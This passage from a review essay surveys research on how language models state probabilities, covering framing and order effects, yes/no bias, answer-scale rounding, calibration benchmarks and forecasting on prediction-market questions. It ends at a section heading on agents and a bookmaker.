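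A gap between a system's direct answer and the figure implied by its related answers is a useful warning, even where arithmetic explains it, because it shows there is an error even when nobody knows the right answer. In one of Potash's items, a laboratory had charged some batteries slowly and others quickly. The question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if the laboratory charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which was the share of the slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity. Most of those batteries came from the better-performing line. DeepSeek's answers to the related questions implied the correct figure, 0.605.

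For every model, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer on fewer than half of the items. On items where the two differed by more than 0.5, Gemini's direct answers had larger average errors than its sums, while the reverse was true for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. A user who sees a large gap can therefore tell that at least one of the two numbers is wrong, but not which is more accurate.

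This may be why making answers coherent doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. The forecaster became more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts didn't reliably improve. The theorem about squared error doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees a lower total error across the whole set of questions, but not a lower error on the one the user asked. For example, adjusting the Canberra pair to make it coherent makes the answer about rain less accurate if it then rains.

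## Experiments on wording, order and answer format in AI systems

Most experiments on wording and order in language models have tested opinions or moral verdicts rather than probabilities, so they don't measure how far a model's probabilities would move. But some are among the most carefully designed in the field, and they show that a model's choice can depend on the letter next to an answer, the answer's place in a list, or the word "no".

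### Surveys given to language models

For *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues altered questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, an opinion survey, in five ways known to change people's answers. The changes were inviting agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that…"), switching between "allow" and "forbid", reversing the options, adding a "don't know" option, and removing the middle option from a scale. As a control, they introduced typing errors, which earlier studies had found not to affect people's answers. They compared 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions, drawing 50 answers to each question from nine models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Meta's Llama 2.

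No model's answers shifted the way people's do on all five alterations, and typing errors changed the answers of every model. The largest Llama 2 behaved most like people, but typing errors still changed its answers to the questions used to test three of the five effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tended to make models less sensitive to the alterations that affect people and more sensitive to typing errors. When typing errors affected both versions of a model, the effect was 81% larger on average in the version with this training. Wording affects people more when their opinions are weak, but it did not affect these models more on questions where their answers varied more.

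Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers topics such as sex, health insurance and income. They recorded the token probability each model assigned to the letter for each answer. Real respondents split almost evenly on some questions, such as whether they are male or female, and nearly all give the same answer to others, such as whether they gave birth in the past year. A given model's answers, however, had a similar spread on every question. Every model also tended to choose the option labelled A, even when A wasn't at the top of the list. Reversing "male" and "female" could therefore make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

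Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options to cancel this tendency. For models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), the averages were close to an equal share for every option, whatever the question. These averages don't show that the models rated the answers equally likely, because a program that always picks A without using the question would give 100% to "male" in one order and 100% to "female" in the other, which averages to 50% each. The near-equal shares could also explain earlier reports that models represent some demographic groups better than others, since the models came closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly divided.

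Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier later ran a much larger test in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (2025), giving 18 models questions from the World Values Survey, altered in ten ways. According to Kang, they ran 334,800 interviews and found that almost all the models favoured the last options. People filling in written surveys tend to favour the first ones. Some experiments find that models prefer option A and others that they prefer the end of the list, so no fixed correction for position would suit every model and format.

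### The verdict, the word "no" and the last option

Suppose a model answers "no" to both "Do you approve of this action?" and "Do you oppose this action?" These answers conflict, but we can't tell from them whether the model tends to reject whatever a question proposes, to write the word "no", or to choose the last option, which in yes/no questions is often "no".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these explanations by changing one feature at a time in balanced pairs. The experiment used twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. It collected 1.35 million answers, each in a new session. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about veterinary care.

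Huang first asked each question with "approve" and with "oppose", and printed either "yes" or "no" first. For each printed order, take the probability that the model endorses the action when the question says "approve", and subtract the probability that it endorses the action when the question says "oppose". A coherent model gets zero. A model that always writes "no" gets −1, because "no" rejects the action in the first question and endorses it in the second. Let *d*ʸ be this difference when "yes" comes first and *d*ⁿ the difference when "no" comes first. A tendency to write "no" lowers both numbers. A tendency to choose the last option lowers *d*ʸ and raises *d*ⁿ. Therefore

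word effect = ½(*d*ʸ + *d*ⁿ), position effect = ½(*d*ʸ − *d*ⁿ).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a *d*ʸ of −0.91, close to the value for a model that always writes "no". The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, which implies a *d*ⁿ of −0.49. Most of the apparent bias was therefore toward the answer "no", and the rest was toward the option in the last position.

This calculation still can't distinguish a bias towards the word "no" from a bias towards negative verdicts, because "no" always expresses a negative verdict. Huang therefore replaced the words with the letters A and B. Each letter stood for the affirmative answer half the time, and Huang also balanced the printed order and the two question wordings. If a model still tends to affirm both that it approves of something and that it opposes it, a preference for a word, letter or position can't be the reason.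 Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment. For Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so the model's bias was towards the word "no" rather than towards negative verdicts.

GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern when it answered without reasoning. Its word effect was only −0.03, so it would pass a yes/no test that balanced both the wording and the printed order. But its verdict attachment was 0.42, the largest of any configuration, and it persisted when Huang replaced A and B with other pairs of labels. The model may have tended both to affirm and to avoid the word "yes", with the two tendencies cancelling out in the yes/no version.

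All 23 configurations had at least one effect whose 95% interval excluded zero. Huang estimated many effects per configuration without adjusting for their number, so chance alone would produce some such intervals. But chance can't plausibly explain effects as large as −0.70 or 0.42.

More reasoning before the answer reduced some of these effects but not others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's difference towards zero by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the position effect, but the word effect remained. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its yes/no difference stayed at about −0.08 at every reasoning setting, so a yes/no test would not have shown the improvement.

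The size of a framing effect also depends on how close the model is to being undecided. Huang estimated each model's view of each dilemma from its ratings on numerical scales. Let θ be this view, from −1 (against the action) to 1 (in favour). If a wording pushes the answer by *m* in one direction and its opposite pushes it by *m* in the other, the probabilities of endorsing the action are

σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) and σ((θ − *m*)/*s*).

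Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and *s* determines how gradual the rise is. If *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, a model with no leaning either way (θ = 0) endorses the action 88% of the time with one wording and 12% with the other. If θ = 0.8, it endorses the action more than 99% of the time with both wordings.

A test that uses only questions on which a model is decided could therefore find no framing effect in a highly susceptible model. Gemini 3 Flash seemed unaffected by wording partly because it was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of them, and its answers still hardly changed with the wording, which is much better evidence of robustness.

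Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, interpret similar reversals as signs of an unstable ethical stance. They asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas, such as that a hospital should, or should not, override a patient's refusal of treatment, and they counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. By this measure, four small open models endorsed the actions 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". The models therefore disagreed with 76% of the "should" proposals and 77% of the "should not" proposals. A habit of answering "disagree" about three times in four, whatever the proposal, would produce the same figures without any change of ethical stance.

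The written responses suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. People who read a sample of them confirmed that some of the instability was real, although the agree/disagree answers overcounted endorsement by 38%. In 13% of the sample, the model's reasoning contradicted its answer.

Huang gave models no answer options and asked them to state a decision in their own words, which other models then classified. The models reached a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses, and these decisions agreed well with their numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). The large commercial models in that experiment therefore seem to have fairly stable views, even though their yes/no answers are unstable. The same may not be true of the small models in Elkins and Chun's study, which have 1 to 4 billion parameters.

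Both experiments concern moral verdicts, but a researcher who reads a probability from the token "yes" faces the same problem. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen's token probabilities often favoured "no" for both a label and its negation. Huang's design could show how much of this came from the word "no", how much from its position, and how much from a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes.

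### Answers that hardly vary

A survey gives a distribution of answers across people. A single model has no such population, so researchers often use the token probabilities of the possible answers instead. Kang tried this with the QQ equality, the rule that the share of people who say yes to one of two questions and no to the other is the same whichever question comes first.

Kang tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were copies with the names swapped to check for memorised answers, and five were new. Kang asked the first question and read the probability of each of the two possible answers. Kang then wrote each answer into the conversation in turn, as though the model had given it, and asked the second question. The probability of each combination of answers is the probability of the first answer multiplied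 by the probability of the second given the first. Kang repeated the procedure with the questions in the opposite order. For the 13 pairs whose answers were labelled with letters, Kang also ran every version with the letters swapped.

The model's answers hardly varied. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer has a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements. When the prompt asked for the model's own judgement, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. When it told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, 7 of the 8 pairs with a known year were saturated.

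In the version that asked for the model's own judgement, the equality held to within 0.02 for five pairs and failed for the other thirteen, after averaging over the two letter assignments. Neither result is much evidence of how the model produces its answers. If a model always gives the same two answers in a given order, the share of mixed answers in that order is either 0 or 1. The equality then either holds exactly, even if the answers look nothing like those in a survey, or fails by the largest possible amount. For one pair from 1979, the difference between the two orders was −0.01 when the model gave its own judgement and −1.00 when it answered as a survey respondent. The nearly equal shares in the Clinton and Gore poll are interesting because they could easily have been further apart.

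The assignment of letters also affected the results. For one pair from 1997, the difference was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other, so the average, 0.18, is not close to either value. Swapping the letters changed the conclusion about whether the equality held for four of the 13 pairs.

Kang's results come from a single small model, and larger models might vary more. But size alone may not solve the problem, since Huang found that Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning switched very abruptly between endorsing and rejecting an action as its view changed. A token probability of 0.99 for "yes" after a question about a politician's honesty doesn't mean that 99% of people would say yes, or that the model would write 99% if asked how likely the politician is to be honest.

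### Answer scales and round numbers

Models use only a few different numbers when they state probabilities. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models exam questions, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, which it did for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right.

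Dai and Wang then tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 50. The 0–20 scale gave the best results for every model. Their measure is the ratio of how well the stated confidence separates a model's right and wrong answers to how well the model's performance would allow. A ratio of 1 means no information is lost. Switching from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because Dai and Wang compute both parts of the ratio from the stated confidences.

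A scale from 0 to 20 has one point for each multiple of five on the 0–100 scale, so a model that rounds to fives loses almost no precision by using it. The less familiar scale may also help if it makes the model less likely to answer with the equivalent of 95 by default. The scale from 0 to 5 did worst, probably because six points are too few to distinguish degrees of confidence.

When Dai and Wang changed the scale from 0–100 to 60–100, the models kept writing numbers near the top. A model that writes 90 on both scales reports a confidence of 0.90 on the first but (90 − 60)/40 = 0.75 on the second. The preference for round numbers also persisted on irregular scales, such as one from 0 to 73.

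Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that the choice between decimals and percentages mattered less. They tested five small open models on a hard exam with ten options per question. When asked for a decimal from 0 to 1, the models stated confidences that averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. When they reworded the request and asked for a percentage, every model was still overconfident, and the error changed by less than 10 percentage points for four of the five.

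Changing the prompt can also stop a model from giving a usable number. With one paraphrase of the task, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence less than 5% of the time on three of the five question sets. It gave one much more often with most other versions of the prompt. A researcher who drops the unreadable answers and averages the rest could miss this failure, and the remaining answers may not be typical.

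### Separate questions, joint questions and earlier answers

In Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return experiment, asking all the questions together removed most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found a drawback to joint questions. They gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places, either one at a time or all in one answer. The joint predictions were more consistent with each other, but less faithful to the given points and to the type of curve named in the prompt. One likely reason is that each number in a joint answer depends on the numbers before it, so an early error can spread to the rest.

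Joint questions also made models less responsive to relevant information. When the prompt included a warning that the points didn't determine a unique curve, the separate predictions spread out more where the curve was uncertain, as they should. The warning had a much weaker effect on joint predictions.

Lei and Cooper measured predicted heights and token probabilities, but a similar problem could arise with stated probabilities of events. Suppose that, in separate sessions, a model gives 0.7 to rain in Canberra and 0.6 to no rain. If someone asks about rain first and no rain second in the same conversation, the model may write 0.7 and then 0.3. In the opposite order, it may write 0.6 for no rain and then 0.4 for rain. The answers within each conversation are coherent, but the probability of rain is 0.7 in one and 0.4 in the other. A test for incoherence within a conversation would miss this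 order effect.

A direct test would ask for both probabilities in both orders, and for each one alone in a separate session. Kang's experiment comes close to this design, but it measures token probabilities for opinions and judgements. Kang also cites work by Sandhan and colleagues on personality tests, in which question order affected some models more than others. Neither result shows how much an earlier answer would change a stated probability.

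The order of evidence can matter as well as the order of questions. Suppose the odds of rain start at 1 to 1, a storm warning triples them, and a report of clear skies then halves them. The final odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6, in either order. The order makes no difference as long as it carries no information and the strength of each piece of evidence doesn't depend on the other.

Lei and Cooper tested the effect of order by revealing the points on a curve to language models one at a time in different orders. A standard statistical method ended with the same predictions and uncertainty whatever the order, but the language models could end with different ones. The models' token confidence typically fell and then recovered as points arrived, and it reached its minimum earlier when the most informative points came first. Lei and Cooper instructed the models to answer without written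 reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

### Rewordings that change little

Some changes of wording hardly affect stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models factual questions using ten versions of the instructions, with differences such as "answer the question" versus "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidences only where the model's answer stayed the same. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across versions. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on science questions and 0.98 on questions about less well-known facts, which correspond to average standard deviations of about one and two percentage points.

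But a model that states 95% for everything would have a perfect robustness score. So Xia and colleagues also drew ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, this sensitivity score was 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on the others. On these figures, a model that states 95% for Canberra would usually state close to 95% for Sydney too. P(True), the token probability that a proposed answer is true, was slightly less robust (0.95 and 0.93) but much more sensitive (0.18 and 0.25).

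*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) also reports high consistency when varying the prompt for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 questions. The implications for users depend on how consistency is measured. Correlation, a common choice, does not detect shifts that affect all the answers equally. If one wording gives three claims probabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and another gives them 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, the correlation is a perfect 1. But a program that accepts claims above 0.75 would accept two of them after the first wording and none after the second. The average difference between the two sets of answers, 0.20, shows the shift.

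High robustness may also depend on the questions. If a model writes 95 or 100 for most factual questions, as Dai and Wang found, a small influence from the wording may not change the number. Potash's questions required models to weigh conflicting reports, which left more room for their answers to change. The noise from rewording those questions, measured near 50%, was roughly 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model.

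Rewording an instruction is also a milder change than many in ordinary conversations. Users mention hopes, guesses and unrelated numbers, and most such remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. A model can therefore give nearly the same confidence across ten versions of an instruction and still change its answer when a user mentions a gut feeling.

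## Comparing stated probabilities with correct answers and real events

A model can state a probability of 95% however each question is worded and still be right only half the time. Researchers check for this by comparing its stated probabilities with an answer key or with whether events later happen.

### Fifteen models and 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated confidence with 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private, so that models can't learn the answers in training. Some questions ask where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Others require several steps of exact arithmetic, or ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask for things a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each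 model answered every question three times, choosing one of four options and giving the probability that its choice was right.

The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score a model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its probability every time.

| Model | Answers right | Brier score | ECE | Brier score for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
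| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.188 |
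| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

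Someone who picks options at random and always states 25% gets an expected Brier score of ¼ × 0.75² + ¾ × 0.25² = 0.1875. The last five models in the table did worse, including Claude Opus 4.1, even though two thirds of its answers were right. This baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because the guesser is usually wrong and a wrong answer stated at 25% gets only a small penalty. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than they would have by always stating their own overall accuracy as the probability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same.

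Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most correct answers, but its Brier score was no better than Claude Opus 4.6's. Claude's probabilities improved on the constant by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini's. Claude was also better calibrated, especially on a smoothed version of the ECE that doesn't use bins (0.059 against 0.115). The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was better calibrated than any of the models, but one person can't represent people in general.

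Some of the miscalibration probably comes from the questions. On those meant to be unknowable, the better models usually stated about 25% but were right much more often than that, so the right option must have been easier to guess than the researchers intended. A model that treated these questions as unknowable would look underconfident.

### How a good Brier score can hide poor calibration

Suppose four forecasters each pick the likelier outcome of 100 events and state the same probability for all their picks. The numbers are invented.

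| Forecaster | Picks that were right | Stated probability | Stated minus actual | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, calibrated | 80 | 80% | 0 | 0.1600 |
| Well informed, overconfident | 80 | 95% | +15 points | 0.1825 |
| Well informed, hedging | 80 | 65% | −15 points | 0.1825 |
| Poorly informed, calibrated | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 |

The overconfident and hedging forecasters are badly calibrated, but they have much better Brier scores than the poorly informed forecaster, who is perfectly calibrated. Being off by 15 percentage points adds only 0.15² = 0.0225 to the score, while making worse picks adds 0.08.

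Neither the Brier score nor the ECE distinguishes overconfidence from hedging towards 50%. The difference matters to users, who will check too few answers from an overconfident model and too many from one that hedges. The average stated probability of the favoured outcome minus the share of picks that were right is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it hedges. By this measure, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about marbles and book words. Nearly all of Gemini's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

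### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this label affects confidence. They showed six open models an exam question with one of its four options as the proposed answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The proposed answer appeared in the assistant's turn in one version and in the user's turn in the other. The models rated all four options in both versions, so the difference in confidence between versions came from whose turn contained the answer, not from the answer itself.

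Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages, and 27 when the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". For stated percentages, the difference was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 but 35 points for the larger Qwen3.

The researchers put the answers into the assistant's turn themselves, so the models hadn't necessarily chosen them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own, not attachment to an answer the model had worked out. Kim and Kang came closer to testing attachment by giving models an answer without saying who had written it. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. This could simply mean that the model still found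 its own answer more plausible.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how confident the model is. This improved the average Brier score by 0.09 to 0.25, but their test favours the remedy. Only one option in four was right, so the correct average confidence was 25%, and almost any change that made these overconfident models less confident would have improved the score. The remedy may help less with answers that a model chooses itself, since these were right 58% to 83% of the time in the same study.

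Training models to follow instructions worsened calibration more than the conversation format did. Based on token probabilities for the four options, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 higher on average after this training than before it. Adding the turn labels raised it by another 0.027.

### Asking for a range instead of a probability

Models often default to writing 95%, so it is useful to fix the probability and ask for a range instead. A 95% credible interval is a range that a forecaster believes has a 95% chance of containing the true value. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked for these intervals on 400 questions about populations, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They tested nine reasoning models, most of them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and two models without extended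 reasoning.

The intervals were far too narrow. Between 9% and 44% of them contained the true value, depending on the model and the effort. Larger models did better. The true value fell within 43% of Claude Opus 4.5's intervals and under 10% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Some questions were vague. For example, how many Germans are "extremely high" in conscientiousness depends on where a dataset draws the line. Vagueness can explain bad estimates but not narrow intervals, because a forecaster who is unsure what a question means should give a wider range.

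With more reasoning, models gave wider intervals, but these did not contain the true value significantly more often. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium effort, but most models showed no such gain. Effort levels are also hard to compare directly because models answered different shares of the questions at each level. At low effort, DeepSeek's model used up its budget while reasoning and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions. The questions it did answer were probably easier.

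In ConfidenceBench, by contrast, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but didn't improve further at the high setting. The difference may lie in the questions, because a model can work out a square root by reasoning longer, but not a health statistic that it never learned.

Hobor and colleagues then corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set the width. For 30% of a model's answers, they measured how far the true value lay from the estimate, as a multiple of the interval's width. If 95% of these true values lay within three widths of the estimate, a new estimate of 40% with an interval from 38% to 42% (4 points wide) would get a corrected interval from 28% to 52%. The correction brought coverage close to the intended 95% for most groups of intervals. The method needs true answers for the questions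 used in the correction, and it guarantees the intended coverage only if new questions resemble them.

### Stated and token probabilities for the same answer

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a model's stated probabilities are better calibrated than probabilities obtained in other ways. Tian and colleagues found that stated probabilities were often better calibrated than the share of sampled answers that agreed. According to Kim and Kang, Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. Changing the prompt in an experiment usually changes the model's answers too, so it is hard to tell why results differ between experiments.

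Kim and Kang calculated the token probability of each model's answers with three different texts before them, keeping the answers, stated probabilities and marks of right or wrong the same. The texts were the bare question followed by "Answer:", the same question with "Answer:" moved into the model's own turn, and the prompt that had originally produced the answer and its stated probability. They took the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage.

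Their five models and four collections of questions make 20 combinations, and the table gives the averages.

| Probability | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, with "Answer:" in the model's turn | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

For each combination, Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of the token probabilities from the ECE of the stated probabilities. With the bare question, the average absolute gap was 0.304. Switching to the original prompt changed the gap by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch changed which method had the lower ECE.

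The table doesn't show this shift because the gains and losses in calibration cancelled out, leaving the average ECE at about 0.31 in both cases. The token probabilities were usually too low after the bare question (0.149 on average) and always too high after the original prompt (0.732). An average of 0.732 is close for a model that is right 70% of the time, but 0.149 is closer for one that is right 20% of the time. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations where more than half the answers were right, and in none of the others.

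The AUROC also changed, so the probabilities did not just rise or fall uniformly. Stated probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones better than token probabilities measured after the bare question, but worse than token probabilities measured after the original prompt. By this measure too, which method did better changed clearly in 8 combinations. It also changed in 5 others, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

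Most of the shift came from the instructions, not from the request for a probability. When Kim and Kang told the model only to give a short guess, the AUROC of its token probabilities rose from 0.549 to 0.722. Adding the request for a probability to an otherwise complete prompt hardly changed the ranking. The instructions probably helped because a model given only a question may begin its reply in many ways, including with a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer depends partly on style.

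The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was about half as large in versions of the five models without instruction training. Marking answers correct only if they exactly matched the answer key lowered accuracy and always shifted the ECE gap in favour of the token probabilities, by 0.181 with the bare question. The method of calculating the ECE made little difference.

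These results show that which method is better calibrated depends on the prompt, how answers are marked and how accurate the model is. They don't overturn the finding by Tian and colleagues, because Kim and Kang didn't test repeated sampling. For a program that decides whether to show a model's own answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability in the prompt that produced the answer.

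On trivia questions whose answers had several accepted spellings, the models stated a probability 11 points higher for the standard form than for an equally correct alternative. Across all the collections, the gap between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one was only 6 points, so the way an answer was written could affect its stated probability more than whether it was true.

### Questions about the future

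A model may have seen the answers to exam questions in training, so its results may reflect memory. A question about next month's election avoids this problem because nobody knows the answer yet. Forecasts also test the kind of probability many users want, which is one for an uncertain event rather than a known fact.

The outcome can still leak to the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through the training data from leaks through the information a forecaster receives. For example, a model tested on old questions with web search may find an article written after the event. Collecting forecasts before the event prevents both kinds of leak.

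Forecasting tests also tend to provide less evidence than the number of questions suggests. One surprise in an election can make the forecasts for ten questions about it all wrong. If 300 questions come in groups of ten, and the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 unrelated questions.

A model may also repeat a probability it finds on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A contract that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar implies a probability of about 70%. A model that repeats this figure will be about as accurate as the market without making its own estimate. This may suit a user who only wants an accurate probability, but it doesn't show how well the model would do where no market exists.

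### Overconfidence on 300 Kalshi questions

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The questions all closed in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The paper reports extreme overconfidence. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, had an ECE of 0.395, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always stated the base rate of 40%.

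The published figures suggest that most of this poor result comes from a misunderstanding about what the numbers meant. The prompt asked for a yes or no, and then for a confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. If it had expected 299 of the events to happen, about 40% of its answers would have been right, but 65% were. It must often have answered "no" and then written 90% to mean that it was 90% sure of "no". Scoring that as a 90% chance of "yes" makes a good forecast look very bad. The figures for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen are also inconsistent, while those for Claude are nearly consistent.

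Nel also gives each model's average confidence in the side it favoured, which largely avoids the problem.

| Model | Answers right | Average confidence | Difference | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 27.7% |
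| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 32.4% |

On this reading, all five models were still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points rather than 40. The result doesn't support Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration. To show that, a study would have to test the same model with less reasoning. Overconfidence can also make probabilities too low. Claude gave 36 events an average probability of about 5%, but 19% of them happened.

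### Hedging on Polymarket questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the text of each question, with no price and no web search. On about 1,500 questions that closed after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). A forecaster who gave the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored 0.216. The larger of two older Qwen models scored 0.210, not significantly different from that baseline, and the smaller one did worse, at 0.234.

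Li, Li and Cong describe the Claude models' forecasts as hedged. Hedging would explain why models of different ages and prices had such similar scores, since forecasts that stay near the base rate can't score much better or worse than the base rate itself. The Brier scores alone don't establish hedging, because an overconfident but slightly better-informed forecaster could get the same score.

The researchers intended the later questions to test forecasting without memory. But according to their list of dates, the training data of three of the four Claude models extended past the end of June 2025, so it may have included some outcomes. The Qwen models provide a rough check because their training data ended in 2023 and couldn't have included any of them. Both families did worse on questions that closed before 2025 than on later ones, by similar amounts. If memory had helped the Claude models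 much, they should have done unusually well on the earlier questions. The results therefore suggest that memory made little difference, though they can't rule out leaks on particular questions.

Newer models weren't better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, a small but statistically significant difference. Topics mattered more. Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. Differences between topics don't directly measure skill, because some topics contain more questions with a near-certain answer. Li, Li and Cong didn't compare the models with Polymarket's own prices, so it's unclear from the results how much better a forecaster could have done.

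### Four agents and a bookmaker

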